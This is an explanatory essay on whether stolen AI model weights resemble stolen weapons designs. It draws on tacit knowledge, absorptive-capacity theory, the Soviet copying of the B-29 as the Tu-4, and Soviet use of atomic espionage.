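# Stolen weapons designs, tacit knowledge and stolen AI model weights

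## Documents, hardware, skill and model weights: the basic ideas

Governments have often tried to copy weapons instead of inventing them. Spies have stolen drawings and reports, and armies have captured enemy aircraft and missiles for engineers to take apart. Copying could save a great deal of work, but governments still had to find materials, build factories and train people before they had a weapon, and that could take years. Historians and sociologists attribute part of this delay to tacit knowledge, which is skill and judgement that people gain by doing a job and have not written down, and perhaps could not. A trained AI model is a set of computer files, and a copy works exactly as well as the original, so a thief might not face the same delay.

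People have long asked what else a rival needs, after stealing a design, to have a working capability. Blueprints alone are not enough, and for most military purposes neither is a single aeroplane.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His purpose was political. Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi feared states, above all Nazi Germany and Stalin's Russia, were destroying the freedom of science, and that he opposed British proposals for the state to plan research. If science depends on knowledge too personal for any state to possess, officials cannot manage science. The idea therefore began as an argument about what a state cannot take from people, though Polanyi was thinking more of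 planners than of spies.

Discussions of weapons commonly use definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge from two sociologists of technology, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995). *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* uses these definitions, the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that weapons work depends on skills that can die out. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that someone can put into words or symbols, and that people can therefore store, copy and pass on by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has fully put into words or symbols, "and perhaps cannot", so it is hard to pass on without the person who has it. The stock example, which MacKenzie repeats in *Knowing Machines*, is riding a bicycle. Most riders could not say how they do it, and children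 do not learn to ride from a list of instructions.

Some knowledge is unwritten only because nobody thought to write it down. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes Iranian engineers who had plenty of information about centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but still lost a significant number of them to a fault they could not at first diagnose. The cause was a small detail in how technicians handled the parts, which probably took weeks to find but can be explained in a sentence. Other knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, can't be taught in words and has to be learned through practice. A thief can fill the first kind of gap with some failed trials or one conversation with the right person, but the second kind requires practice or a recruit who has already had it.

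The cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, looks like a mixture of the two. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley invented it and published many papers on it, yet according to Dennis, other laboratories often could not build one without a Berkeley student. Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure he could build a cyclotron in Washington. Nobody was keeping the design secret, so secrecy can't explain the difficulty.

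What counts as tacit also changes over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA. At first, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to get it to work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a machine, so although the skill still exists, a user today needs little more than training on the machine. A product that the recipient can use on arrival, with little further development, is called turnkey. Much of the argument about stolen AI models is over whether they are turnkey.

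A lack of tacit knowledge can delay a weapons programme, which gives the original owner time, but it is not an absolute barrier. Dennis thinks that a programme without this knowledge will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it altogether.

### Absorptive capacity

Whether a thief can fill such gaps depends on what the thief already knows. Two American management scholars, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, developed a theory of how prior knowledge helps companies learn from one another. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, proposed that doing research and development (R&D) makes a firm better at learning from others' research, as well as producing new information, which economists had usually treated as its only product. They called this ability absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal (1990),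 in *Absorptive Capacity*, define it as the ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends, and argue that it depends largely on prior related knowledge. They draw partly on psychology, including a finding that students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, Lisp, much more effectively than students who started with Lisp.

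Their model of where a firm's technical knowledge comes from fits on one line:

$$z_i = M_i + \gamma_i\left(\theta \sum_{j \neq i} M_j + T\right)$$

- $z_i$ is the amount that firm $i$ adds to its stock of technical knowledge.
- $M_i$ is the firm's own investment in R&D.
- $\sum M_j$ is the R&D of all the other firms in the industry, added up.
- $\theta$ is the share of that rival research which leaks out, between 0 (perfect secrecy) and 1 (no secrecy).
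- $T$ is knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities and government laboratories.
- $\gamma_i$ is the firm's absorptive capacity: the fraction of all this outside knowledge that it can actually use, again between 0 and 1.

Because $\gamma_i$ rises with $M_i$, a firm's own research adds to the sum both directly and by letting the firm use more of what others have found.

Suppose, for illustration, that the other firms do 100 units of research, half of it leaks ($\theta$ = 0.5), and universities supply another 50. The pool of outside knowledge is then 50 + 50 = 100. A strong firm does 40 units of its own research and can use 60 per cent of the pool, so it gains 40 + 60 = 100. A weak firm does 4 units and can use 5 per cent, so it gains 4 + 5 = 9.

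The model has no term for theft, but we can easily add it by assuming that both firms steal everything their rivals know, which raises $\theta$ to 1 and the pool to 150. The strong firm now gains 40 + 90 = 130, which is 30 more than before. The weak firm gains 4 + 7.5 = 11.5, which is 2.5 more. The theft is worth twelve times as much to the strong firm, which needed it less, even though both firms stole the same papers.

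The size of this disadvantage depends on what there is to learn. Cohen and Levinthal expect outside knowledge to be harder to absorb when it is complex, when it builds on many earlier findings, when the field moves fast, when less of it is written down, and when it was produced without the recipient's needs in mind. Most of these conditions would apply to stolen weapons documents. They were written for colleagues who had the same training and could ask the writers questions in person.

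At the theory's other extreme, anyone can absorb a piece of outside knowledge without special expertise. Cohen and Levinthal note that a firm's own research then makes no difference to how much it absorbs. In the example, $\gamma$ becomes 1 for both firms, and the theft is worth 50 units to each. Much of the dispute over stolen AI models is about how close they come to this case, and for which purposes.

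Cohen and Levinthal tested the theory on 1,719 business units belonging to 318 American firms, using a survey of R&D managers and figures on research spending from 1975 to 1977. They could not observe absorption directly, so they reasoned that if firms do research partly in order to learn, they should do more of it where useful outside knowledge is harder to learn from. They took basic science to be harder to learn from than applied science because it is less closely aimed at a firm's problems. As they predicted, research spending rose with the relevance of basic science to an industry but not with the relevance of applied science. The exception was computer science, an applied field whose relevance did go with higher spending. They suggest that its rapid pace was the reason, which is plausible, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the result. Later studies have added support,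 including one of industries across thirteen rich countries that Leahy and Neary (2007) cite in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*. All of this evidence is about companies in the open economy, so it applies to espionage only by analogy.

The formula is a simplification, and some of what it leaves out matters a good deal for weapons. Leahy and Neary object that it makes absorptive capacity depend only on a firm's own research, and not on how much rival research there is to absorb. It implies that a firm able to use 5 per cent of one stolen report could also use 5 per cent of a warehouse full of them, which seems doubtful. The formula also treats all knowledge as interchangeable, so that plenty of one kind makes up for a lack of another, but an engine with nine-tenths of its parts does not produce nine-tenths of its power. Finally, the formula covers only knowledge and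 omits physical inputs such as ore, machine tools and electricity.

The same omission appears when analysts apply the idea to states instead of firms. Cheung (2014), in *The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research, Development*, splits absorption into four steps (acquiring foreign technology, assimilating it, transforming it to fit local work, and exploiting it in actual output). Cheung counts espionage and reverse engineering, which is working out how to make a thing by studying a finished example, among the means. A 2006 assessment put China's assimilation effort at about 400 centres and 50,000 people who collected, analysed and passed on technical information, most of it from open publications. Yet Cheung identifies a major bottleneck at the last step, where China lacked the advanced manufacturing that precision products need. That gap was partly in skill and partly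 in plant, and it is hard to tell from outside how much was due to each, a difficulty that recurs throughout the history of stolen weapons.

### Weights, training and inference

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very long calculation. The computer converts text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with other numbers stored in the model, called weights, to predict the next word or piece of a word. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The weights and the code that carries out the calculation together make up the working model.

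The weights come from training rather than being chosen by hand. The developer starts with more or less random numbers, has the model predict the next word in a passage, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The computers repeat this over trillions of words. In further rounds of training, the developer rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. For a leading model, the whole process takes a vast number of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and data, and staff who know how to keep it from going wrong.

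Inference is running a model after training. The weights stay fixed, and the model answers a user's question piece by piece, with each new piece becoming part of the input for the next. One answer takes very little computation compared with training, but serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies on long tasks, requires a great many chips.

A finished model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary portable drive.

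Model weights don't fit neatly into either explicit or tacit knowledge. They are explicit in that they are symbols in a file, which anyone who has it can copy by impersonal means. But no engineer can read them as instructions, and they enable a computer to do things that nobody has managed to write down as rules. In 1996 MacKenzie called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines, which was fair for programs in which people had to write out every rule. Training at least partly avoids this barrier because the model learns from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. A weights file can therefore transfer something like skill without a skilled person going with it. The file carries the model's skill at its tasks, but most of the skill of the people who trained it, including what they learned from failed runs, stays with them.

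### What a thief takes and what it wants

A thief may obtain three kinds of thing. The first is documents, such as drawings, reports and specifications. These contain only explicit knowledge, which the thief must still turn into an object. The second is a physical example, such as a captured aircraft. The thief can examine its dimensions and materials and see that it works, which resolves many questions that documents leave open, but can learn little from it about how its makers produced it. The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber, began from physical examples. The third is a finished product that can be copied perfectly, so the thief can have as many more as it likes without understanding how anyone made the first. Software and model weights are both of this kind, and a cutting from a prize plant comes close.

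The thief's purpose matters at least as much. It may only want to use what it took. A trained crew can fly a captured bomber until the spare parts run out, even if their country could not build its landing gear. Producing the bomber in quantity is a much larger undertaking because it takes an industry. Improving it is a different kind of task because engineers have to know why the designers chose that design, and a finished object seldom shows the alternatives they tried and abandoned.

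For AI models, the matching tasks are running a stolen model, running it at useful scale, and building its successor. Running a model at scale requires computing capacity, much as mass-producing a weapon requires a factory. A thief can copy the weights at almost no cost, but the amount of work the thief can get from the model depends on how many chips are available to run it.

The theory of absorptive capacity would predict that a thief has the most trouble building a successor. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never be able to take in new findings, however valuable, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". Aghion and Jaravel's *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* sets out a growth model with a related result for countries. In the model, a country raises its productivity partly by imitating the world's leaders and partly by innovating, and the gain from imitation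 shrinks to nothing as the country catches up. A thief can match the leader by copying, but it needs its own researchers to get ahead, or even to keep pace once the thefts stop.

The claim to test is that a barrier that protected weapons designs does not protect model weights. A thief who stole a state's blueprints still had to develop the skill and industry to use them, which took years in which the state could respond. On this view, a thief who steals a developer's weights has the finished product, so that barrier is gone. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have argued along these lines.

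The main doubt about stolen weights is that they come without the chips and power to run them, the engineers who keep a large service working, or the methods that produced them, while the original developer goes on training better models. How much this matters depends partly on what delayed the states that stole weapons designs, which takes some work to establish from the evidence. If they mostly lacked skill, stolen weights are something new, because the file already contains the skill. If the delay came mostly from shortages of uranium, aluminium and factories, a thief who has the weights but too few chips is in a similar position.

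## How the Soviet Union copied the B-29

The Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber helps separate the effects of missing skill from those of missing materials and factories, because the copiers had nearly everything else. They had three complete aircraft, some of the manuals, an experienced design team and Stalin's personal backing. They still took almost two years to fly a copy, and by most accounts the air force did not have it fully in service until 1949.

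### Three bombers and a stalled design

Boeing's B-29 Superfortress was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War. Its crew worked in pressurised cabins, and its gunners aimed by remote control with the help of early computers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), the programme cost the United States about $3 billion, more than the atomic bomb project. The Soviet air force had as many as 15,000 aircraft in the spring of 1945, but Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* cites estimates that only 32 were serviceable four-engined bombers, all of an outdated type called the Pe-8. Soviet officials had asked several times for B-29s under Lend-Lease, the American programme for supplying allies, but the United States had refused.

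The Soviet Union acquired its B-29s by accident. On 29 July 1944, an American crew returning from a raid on Manchuria landed a faulty B-29 at Vladivostok, on the Soviet Pacific coast. Two more crews landed in November, and a fourth B-29 crashed in the region. The Soviet Union was still neutral in the war with Japan, so it interned the men and the aircraft. It let the men leave through Iran but kept the bombers.

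Flying one of the B-29s was fairly easy. Semyon Reidel, a naval test pilot who knew English and had delivered many Lend-Lease aircraft to the front, studied the first B-29 for a few weeks with a dictionary and the manuals the Americans had left on board. His team relabelled every switch, and he took off in the plane on 9 January 1945. Building one was much harder because the alloys, guns, electronics and pressurised cabins were all beyond what Soviet industry could then produce.

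Andrei Tupolev, one of the country's leading aircraft designers, was already working on a Soviet equivalent called Samolet 64 ("Aircraft 64"). Stalin had jailed him in the late 1930s on an absurd charge of helping German designers, and he had spent part of his sentence running a design team in a prison workshop. Smithsonian magazine dates the start of Samolet 64 to January 1945, but Military Review's *Bomber "T". Between Pe-8 and Tu-4*, which covers the project in more detail, dates it to an assignment in September 1943. Tupolev had a mock-up ready a year after that assignment. The air force inspected it and asked for changes, including a radar, then inspected it again in February 1945 and asked for more. Soviet industry could not make much of the equipment and weaponry the inspectors wanted. A captured B-29 would not solve this problem by itself, because a copy would need equipment just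 as advanced.

On 22 June 1945 Stalin cancelled Tupolev's own design, Samolet 64, and ordered him to copy the B-29 exactly. Tupolev thought this foolhardy and expected Samolet 64 to have a longer range and carry a larger payload. He asked for at least three years, according to *Tupolev* (Duffy and Kandalov, 1996), a history of the design bureau where Kandalov had worked for more than fifty years. Stalin gave Tupolev until the August 1947 air show.

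Stalin insisted on an exact copy for a practical reason. Changing one part of an aircraft usually forces changes to the parts around it, and with hundreds of suppliers, those changes could have gone on for years. The order probably also helped by ending the argument over what to build, because the air force had little room to request improvements to a design that had to match the B-29.

### Taking the aircraft apart

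Tupolev's team dismantled one of the three aircraft, kept one on the ground for reference and sent the third for flight tests and crew training. Starting in July 1945, the engineers removed parts in the reverse of the order in which Boeing had put them together, which must have given them some idea of how to assemble a copy. They numbered, weighed, measured and photographed each part, wrote a description of it and passed the part to a design team to draw. A factory somewhere in the Soviet Union then had to make a duplicate.

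According to Smithsonian magazine, about 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories, research institutes and other bodies were involved. The magazine reports about 105,000 parts and 40,000 detailed drawings, as does CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, a 2001 report on the same research. Other accounts give 105,000 drawings, which seems to confuse the number of drawings with the number of parts.

Getting all these organisations to deliver was as hard as the engineering. They answered to different ministries, whose staff had little contact with one another. Tupolev persuaded a deputy head of the government to have each ministry name a senior official responsible for its parts. Anyone whose parts were late or badly made had to explain themselves to Lavrentiy Beria, the feared overseer of state security. A dispatcher filled out four cards for every part, so that Tupolev, the two ministries concerned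 and the factory all had the same record. Two floors of Tupolev's offices were used to display components, with the deadline and the responsible manager's name beside each. At the busiest times, some workers had one day off a month.

Fear affected the copy itself. The engineers copied a repair patch on the fuselage and the exact colours of the interior, though the popular story that they also reproduced flak damage on the wings is an exaggeration. Leonid Kerber, a radio and navigation specialist who worked closely with Tupolev and whose memoir is the main source for the project, said that copying these pointless details protected the team from an accusation of disobeying Stalin. Engineers who cannot tell which details matter also have to copy all of them, but Kerber did not give that as the reason. Meanwhile, Tupolev was quietly changing much more important things.

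### What engineers could not learn by measuring

The engineers could not work out from measurements alone how to make each material, how far a part could differ from its drawing before it failed, or how a factory should organise the work.

Soviet laboratories analysed the composition of the B-29's alloys, and metalworkers then altered their usual methods to produce suitable metal. Manufacturers need to know more than the composition, because the same ingredients can give a strong metal or a weak one depending on how the mill heats and works them. Plastics, rubber, synthetic fabrics and lubricants caused particular trouble, and Duffy and Kandalov report that whole Soviet industries had to change to supply them.

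Even where the aluminium for the skin was suitable, its thickness was a problem. The B-29's standard sheet was 1/16 of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, and Soviet mills, which worked in metric sizes, could not produce it. A thinner sheet might have been too weak, while a 1.8-millimetre sheet would have weighed 13 per cent more, and extra weight on that scale would have greatly reduced the bomber's range. The engineers therefore worked out how strong each part needed to be and chose a thickness to suit. They used sheet between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick, which made some areas stronger than the original, and the finished aircraft weighed only about 1 per cent more than a B-29. Because this required calculating loads as well as measuring parts, even an "exact" copy needed people who could have designed a large aircraft themselves.

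Duffy and Kandalov instead write that Tupolev kept the American measurements for both skin and wiring and made Soviet suppliers adjust. They point out that using the nearest metric size of wire changes its conductivity as well as its weight. Smithsonian magazine and Air & Space Forces Magazine both describe metric sheet, and Smithsonian gives the thicknesses, so the magazines are probably right about the skin. Duffy and Kandalov may still be right about the wiring and other components, since they report that Soviet craftsmen in many industries went on using inches for more than twenty years.

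Measuring a part does not reveal its tolerance, the range of sizes that will still fit and work. Boeing's drawings would have specified the tolerance. Having three aircraft presumably helped a little, because the engineers could compare the same part on each, but they also relied on repeated trials. At regular meetings, Tupolev compared the American originals with samples from Soviet factories, along with their weights and test results, and often told the factories to do better, and quickly.

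The team did not copy all of the B-29's electronics. It fitted a Soviet device for identifying friendly aircraft because it could not duplicate the American one. The B-29's short-wave radio was an old design, so the team copied a better one from the B-25 bombers that the United States had supplied under Lend-Lease.

The team had no similar workaround for the gun control system. Large openings for guns would have let the air out of the B-29's pressurised cabins, so the gunners sat behind transparent domes and aimed turrets elsewhere on the aircraft, while General Electric's analogue computers did the calculations. The system needed intricate parts and switches that Soviet factories had never made. I. I. Toropov, the engineer in charge, got a copy to work, which amazed both Tupolev and Western observers, and the team replaced the American machine guns with larger Soviet cannon. The working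 copy is probably the best evidence that Soviet engineers could master an unfamiliar system by taking it apart.

The team gained some practice with pressurisation from the Tu-70, an airliner that Tupolev developed alongside the bomber. The airliner flew in November 1946 and had a new, Soviet-designed fuselage, the first pressurised one in the country. Controlling the cabin air remained difficult. On one early flight of the bomber from Kazan to Moscow, hot air filled the cabins and nobody could get the air conditioning to work. The passengers arrived so drenched in sweat that their hosts cancelled the welcoming reception.

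Soviet industry could not make some parts in time. Its factories could not produce tyres as large as the B-29's, so agents bought them in the West as war surplus. *An American in Moscow*, an article from Ingenium, which runs Canada's national science museums, describes a 1946 attempt by the Soviet government to buy B-29 wheels, tyres and brakes. Many Western experts still dismissed reports of a Soviet copy because they believed Soviet industry was too backward to produce one.

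Finally, engineers can learn little from a finished bomber about how to make hundreds more. Factory No. 22 in Kazan needed new machine tools, templates and jigs (frames that hold parts in position during assembly), and thousands of workers had to learn new skills. During the war, Soviet factories had built huge numbers of simple, sturdy aircraft with a largely unskilled workforce, whereas Boeing had specified smooth joints and flush rivets all over the B-29 to reduce drag.

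### What Soviet engineers already knew

The Soviet Union had been learning from American aircraft since the 1930s, and as a result Tupolev did not have to copy the B-29's engine, the Wright R-3350, which was large and unreliable and had eighteen cylinders. The Soviet engine designer Arkadiy Shvetsov could supply a substitute that also derived from Wright designs. His organisation had started by building a smaller, nine-cylinder Wright engine under licence, at first from imported kits and later with metric parts. Soviet factories made almost 14,000 of these engines, and Shvetsov's organisation then designed eighteen-cylinder engines of its own.

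The Soviet Union needed several attempts to develop an engine of roughly the same class as the B-29's. The first of the large engines failed its tests in 1938, with cracked connecting rods and burnt valves. Its successor, the M-71, passed its official tests in the autumn of 1942, but for the next few years the country had no spare factory capacity to produce it. The engine that finally went into the Soviet bomber, the ASh-73TK, was developed from the M-71 and produced about 2,300 horsepower, slightly more than the American engine's 2,200. According to *Tu-4 BULL*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, it kept the B-29's turbocharger, magneto and heat-resistant bearings.

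Soviet engineers also had experience with airframes. Tupolev had promoted all-metal aircraft since the early 1920s, when he had to help set up Soviet production of suitable aluminium. By 1940 the country had the world's largest force of four-engined bombers. Soviet factories also built the American DC-3 airliner under licence, and Tupolev's chief deputy on the B-29 project, Dmitry Markov, had worked on adapting another American aircraft. The air regiment that received the flyable B-29 already had American bombers (nineteen B-25s, twelve B-17s and a B-24) and more pilots with experience of American aircraft than any other unit.

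The Soviet Union therefore had high absorptive capacity for large aircraft, even though it was well behind the United States. This capacity helped most where Soviet engineers had done the most research of their own, as Cohen and Levinthal would predict. Shvetsov's years of work allowed him to use only a few American components. In plastics and electronics, where Soviet industry had done less research, the team had to copy more closely, find a substitute or wait for suppliers to catch up.

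### From first flight to service

The first copy left the Kazan factory on 28 February 1947 and first flew on 19 May, piloted by the test pilot Nikolai Rybko. The air force called it the Tu-4. On 3 August, in time for Stalin's deadline, three Tu-4s flew over the Moscow air show. Western observers assumed that they were the three missing B-29s. Then the Tu-70 airliner flew past, and the observers realised that the Soviet Union was building its own. The Tu-70's wings, tail, engines and undercarriage had been taken from an American B-29.

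The factory assigned the first twenty aircraft to the state trials, and flight tests continued into 1949. Duffy and Kandalov describe the trials as largely free of serious problems. Kandalov had spent his career at Tupolev's bureau, which may explain why their account is more favorable than Smithsonian magazine's. The magazine reports overheating engines, runaway propellers and repeated landing gear failures. One pilot had to land with his undercarriage only partly extended. Another ordered his crew to jump after an engine caught fire, and nine of the eleven had jumped before the fire went out and he landed safely. Some of these faults came from the B-29 itself. Vladimir Rigmant, director of the Tupolev museum, told an audience in 2001, "Our engines caught on fire as well as the American ones."

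The sources also differ about when the bomber entered service. Ingenium dates this to 1948 and full operation to mid-1949, after air and ground crews had worked hard to master such a complex machine. Duffy and Kandalov write that the first aircraft reached the air force early in 1949. By 1950 the air force had nine regiments of 32 bombers each. Factories in Kuibyshev and Moscow joined Kazan in producing them, and the three had built 847 by the time production ended in 1952, according to Duffy and Kandalov and to FAS. Smithsonian magazine gives 845. Ingenium gives about 1,000, the number Stalin originally ordered, and Western analysts at the time estimated as many as 1,300.

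The copy performed almost as well as the original. Duffy and Kandalov give a top speed of 570 kilometres per hour, against 576 for the B-29, and a range of 4,900 kilometres with five tonnes of bombs, against 5,000.

### Was this slow or fast?

Compared with the B-29's own development, copying saved surprisingly little time.

| | B-29 | Tu-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Government order | August 1940 | June 1945 |
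| First flight | September 1942 | May 1947 |
| In service | First combat, June 1944 | First deliveries, early 1949 |
| Order to first flight | 25 months | 23 months |
| Order to service | 46 months | About 43 months |

Boeing had to invent the B-29 and Tupolev had three of them to copy, yet the two programmes took almost the same time. This supports the view that most of the work in a complex weapon is in making it, and that having a perfect example does not remove that work.

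The comparison is a little unfair to Tupolev, though. The first B-29 to fly was a prototype, and production aircraft appeared only in 1943, about three years after the order, whereas the first Tu-4 came off a production line after twenty months. The United States was also at war and sent the B-29 into combat with many of its faults unsolved, while the Soviet Union could test the Tu-4 for longer. And Tupolev had to start with a weaker industry, in a country that had just fought the largest land war in history.

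The time saved by copying is better judged by how long the Soviet Union would have taken to develop its own heavy bomber. According to Ingenium, the commanders of the Soviet long-range bomber force did not expect one to enter service until the early 1950s. If they were right, copying saved a few years at most.

Samolet 64 might have been a better aircraft than the Tu-4. Its planned range was 6,500 kilometres with four tonnes of bombs, according to FAS, compared with 5,400 kilometres for the Tu-4 with three tonnes. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, gives it a maximum load of 18 tonnes, roughly double that of the Tu-4. But these are design estimates for an aircraft that never got beyond a mock-up, and aircraft tend to come out heavier than planned. The B-29's great advantage was that it was already known to work. Samolet 64 would also have needed equipment that Soviet industry had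 not yet learned to make.

Military Review describes a more modest alternative, an improved version of the old Pe-8 bomber. Its designers had completed 4,483 working drawings and the Kazan factory had made some parts when the government stopped the work in March 1944, months before the first B-29 landed. A 1945 proposal to revive it lost out to the copying project. The article argues reasonably that this left the country without a modern heavy bomber for more than two years. But its claim that the improved Pe-8 could have served well until 1949 again relies on figures for an aircraft that nobody completed.

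It is hard to say how much of the time was spent acquiring skill. Von Hardesty, the Smithsonian curator who led the research into the Tu-4, told reporters that the design work took the first year and production the second. But much of the first year's work was finding ways to produce materials that the country did not have, and part of the second year was spent training workers, so the two stages don't separate the time spent gaining knowledge from the time spent setting up factories.

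Problems with materials, components and factories seem to have caused more of the delay than a lack of unwritten skill did. None of these histories describes a part that Soviet engineers had the right materials and machines to make but couldn't because they were missing some American trick. The troubles with the landing gear and propellers might have been such cases, but American crews had propeller trouble too. However, participants wrote much of the record decades later, and people tend to leave small workshop tricks out of memoirs. The speed of the project also depended on conditions that few copiers could match, including an experienced designer, hundreds of organisations under one command and managers who feared prison.

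### An outdated bomber and a stronger industry

The B-29 design was already about three years old when Tupolev began to copy it. In December 1947, four months after the Moscow air show, Boeing flew the next generation of bomber, the jet-powered B-47, while Soviet crews were still learning to operate the Tu-4. During the Korean War, jet fighters shot down American B-29s, which strengthened the Soviet view that the Tu-4 was obsolete. The Tu-4 also could not reach Chicago or New York and return. But it gave the Soviet Union a way to carry its first atomic bombs, and it alarmed the United States and Canada into building expensive air defences against it and the bombers they expected to follow.

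Duffy and Kandalov write that Stalin saw the project as a key to modernising the whole aviation industry, and the order for an exact copy was well suited to this. If Tupolev had been free to design around his suppliers' weaknesses, as he did with the engine, many of them would have gone on making what they already made. Instead, hundreds of factories had to produce unfamiliar alloys, plastics and instruments to an outside standard that they could not negotiate. The copying was a form of research and development, so it added to the country's absorptive capacity as well as drawing on it.

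The bombers Tupolev's bureau built next are good evidence of this. The bureau enlarged the Tu-4 into the Tu-85, which flew in 1951 with a range of about 12,000 kilometres, roughly double the Tu-4's. The government did not put the Tu-85 into production because jet and turboprop engines were about to make piston engines obsolete, so Tupolev used it as the basis for the Tu-95, a turboprop bomber with new Soviet engines and propellers. The Tu-95 flew in 1952 and began to replace the Tu-4 in 1956. Sergei Korolev, who led the Soviet space programme, borrowed Tupolev's method of making senior officials in each ministry answer for their suppliers.

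This progress also had sources other than copying the B-29. For example, Tupolev's first experiments with jet bombers used British Rolls-Royce engines, and the bureau had designed large aircraft long before it saw a B-29. Smithsonian magazine credits the project with establishing a base for a more sophisticated industry but notes that Soviet technology remained inferior, which seems right. The Soviet Union spent almost four years getting a bomber that was out of date when it arrived, but within a few more years the same engineers had designed one that could reach the United States and return.

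## How the Soviet Union used stolen atomic bomb documents

While Tupolev was copying the B-29, other Soviet engineers were copying the atomic bomb that the Tu-4 would carry. Soviet spies had supplied thousands of pages of documents, including a detailed description of an American bomb, but almost no hardware, and the engineers had no bomb to take apart. The project therefore shows more clearly than the Tu-4 how much a country can do with documents alone.

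An atomic bomb needs either enriched uranium or plutonium as fuel, and both are scarce. Huge plants separate enriched uranium from natural uranium, while plutonium forms inside nuclear reactors. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, made both. Its design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped one uranium bomb and one plutonium bomb on Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium bomb, on 29 August 1949.

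### What the spies supplied

In the summer of 1941 a committee of British physicists concluded in the secret MAUD report that an atomic bomb was feasible. Soviet intelligence had a summary by that autumn. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that American scientists got the British results at about the same time. According to *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history published by OSTI, the summary probably came from John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, although he later denied it.

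The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who joined the British programme in 1941 and offered his services to Soviet intelligence late that year. He passed on British research, then moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 with a group of British scientists. According to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's (1995) newspaper summary of their research, he supplied a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Ord dates the detailed information to October 1945, perhaps because it took some months to reach Soviet scientists.

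Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he approached Soviet intelligence late in 1944. His account was less detailed than Fuchs's, but it was a useful check on it because neither man knew the other was a spy. David Greenglass, an army machinist, described components he had worked on. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) names another spy, the engineer Oscar Seborer, whom two historians identified only that year.

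Spies outside Los Alamos reported on reactors and fuel production. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, also handed over small samples of purified uranium. An unidentified source supplied 237 summaries of American research papers in the spring of 1943. One batch of documents in 1944 came to about 3,000 pages, and a later Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000 pages.

### Who in Moscow could read the documents

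The Soviet government did almost nothing with the MAUD summary for a year. German armies were approaching Moscow, and a bomb that might take three years to build would not help stop them. Beria, Stalin's security chief and overseer of foreign intelligence, thought the material from his British spies was suspiciously good. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, writes that Stalin dismissed the early reports as disinformation meant to divert Soviet resources from the war.

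Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, and early in 1943 Igor Kurchatov, a 40-year-old nuclear physicist from Leningrad, took charge of it. Kurchatov had first seen the intelligence a few months earlier. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says Kurchatov reported that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought, and that very good physicists had clearly written the British report.

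Kurchatov could judge this because he and his colleagues had been working on the same questions. In 1941 two of them, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, had calculated how much fuel a bomb would need. They used an openly published article by Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, who also based his secret work for the British government on it. Khariton had also taken his doctorate at Cambridge. Shamberg calls Soviet pre-war nuclear research outstanding, but according to a 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, nuclear physics was not a particular Soviet strength. Even if the review is right, Soviet physicists had the absorptive capacity to understand what the spies sent.

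Very few Soviet scientists were allowed to see the stolen documents. Kurchatov showed some of them to Khariton, but he could not tell most colleagues where his information came from. Many assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition. Some participants learned about the intelligence only around the time the Soviet Union collapsed, and they were dismayed by how much had come from spies.

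This secrecy must have wasted effort, since specialists could not study documents on their own subjects or send the spies questions. But it also made them solve the problems themselves, with guidance from someone who had some idea of the answers. They probably learned more that way than by following instructions.

### How Kurchatov and Beria used them

Kurchatov first used the intelligence to decide what to work on. In March 1943 he told the government that plutonium might fuel a bomb and that a reactor could produce it from natural uranium. No Soviet laboratory had any plutonium at the time. The later reports from Los Alamos were important because they described properties of plutonium that Soviet scientists could not measure.

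The project stayed small until the war ended. Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees in April 1944, only 25 of them scientists, and in May 1945 he and Beria asked for 400 more. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin set up a Special Committee under Beria with authority over every ministry. The following January, he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. The committee created Bureau No. 2, under the NKVD spymaster Pavel Sudoplatov, to translate and process the foreign documents.

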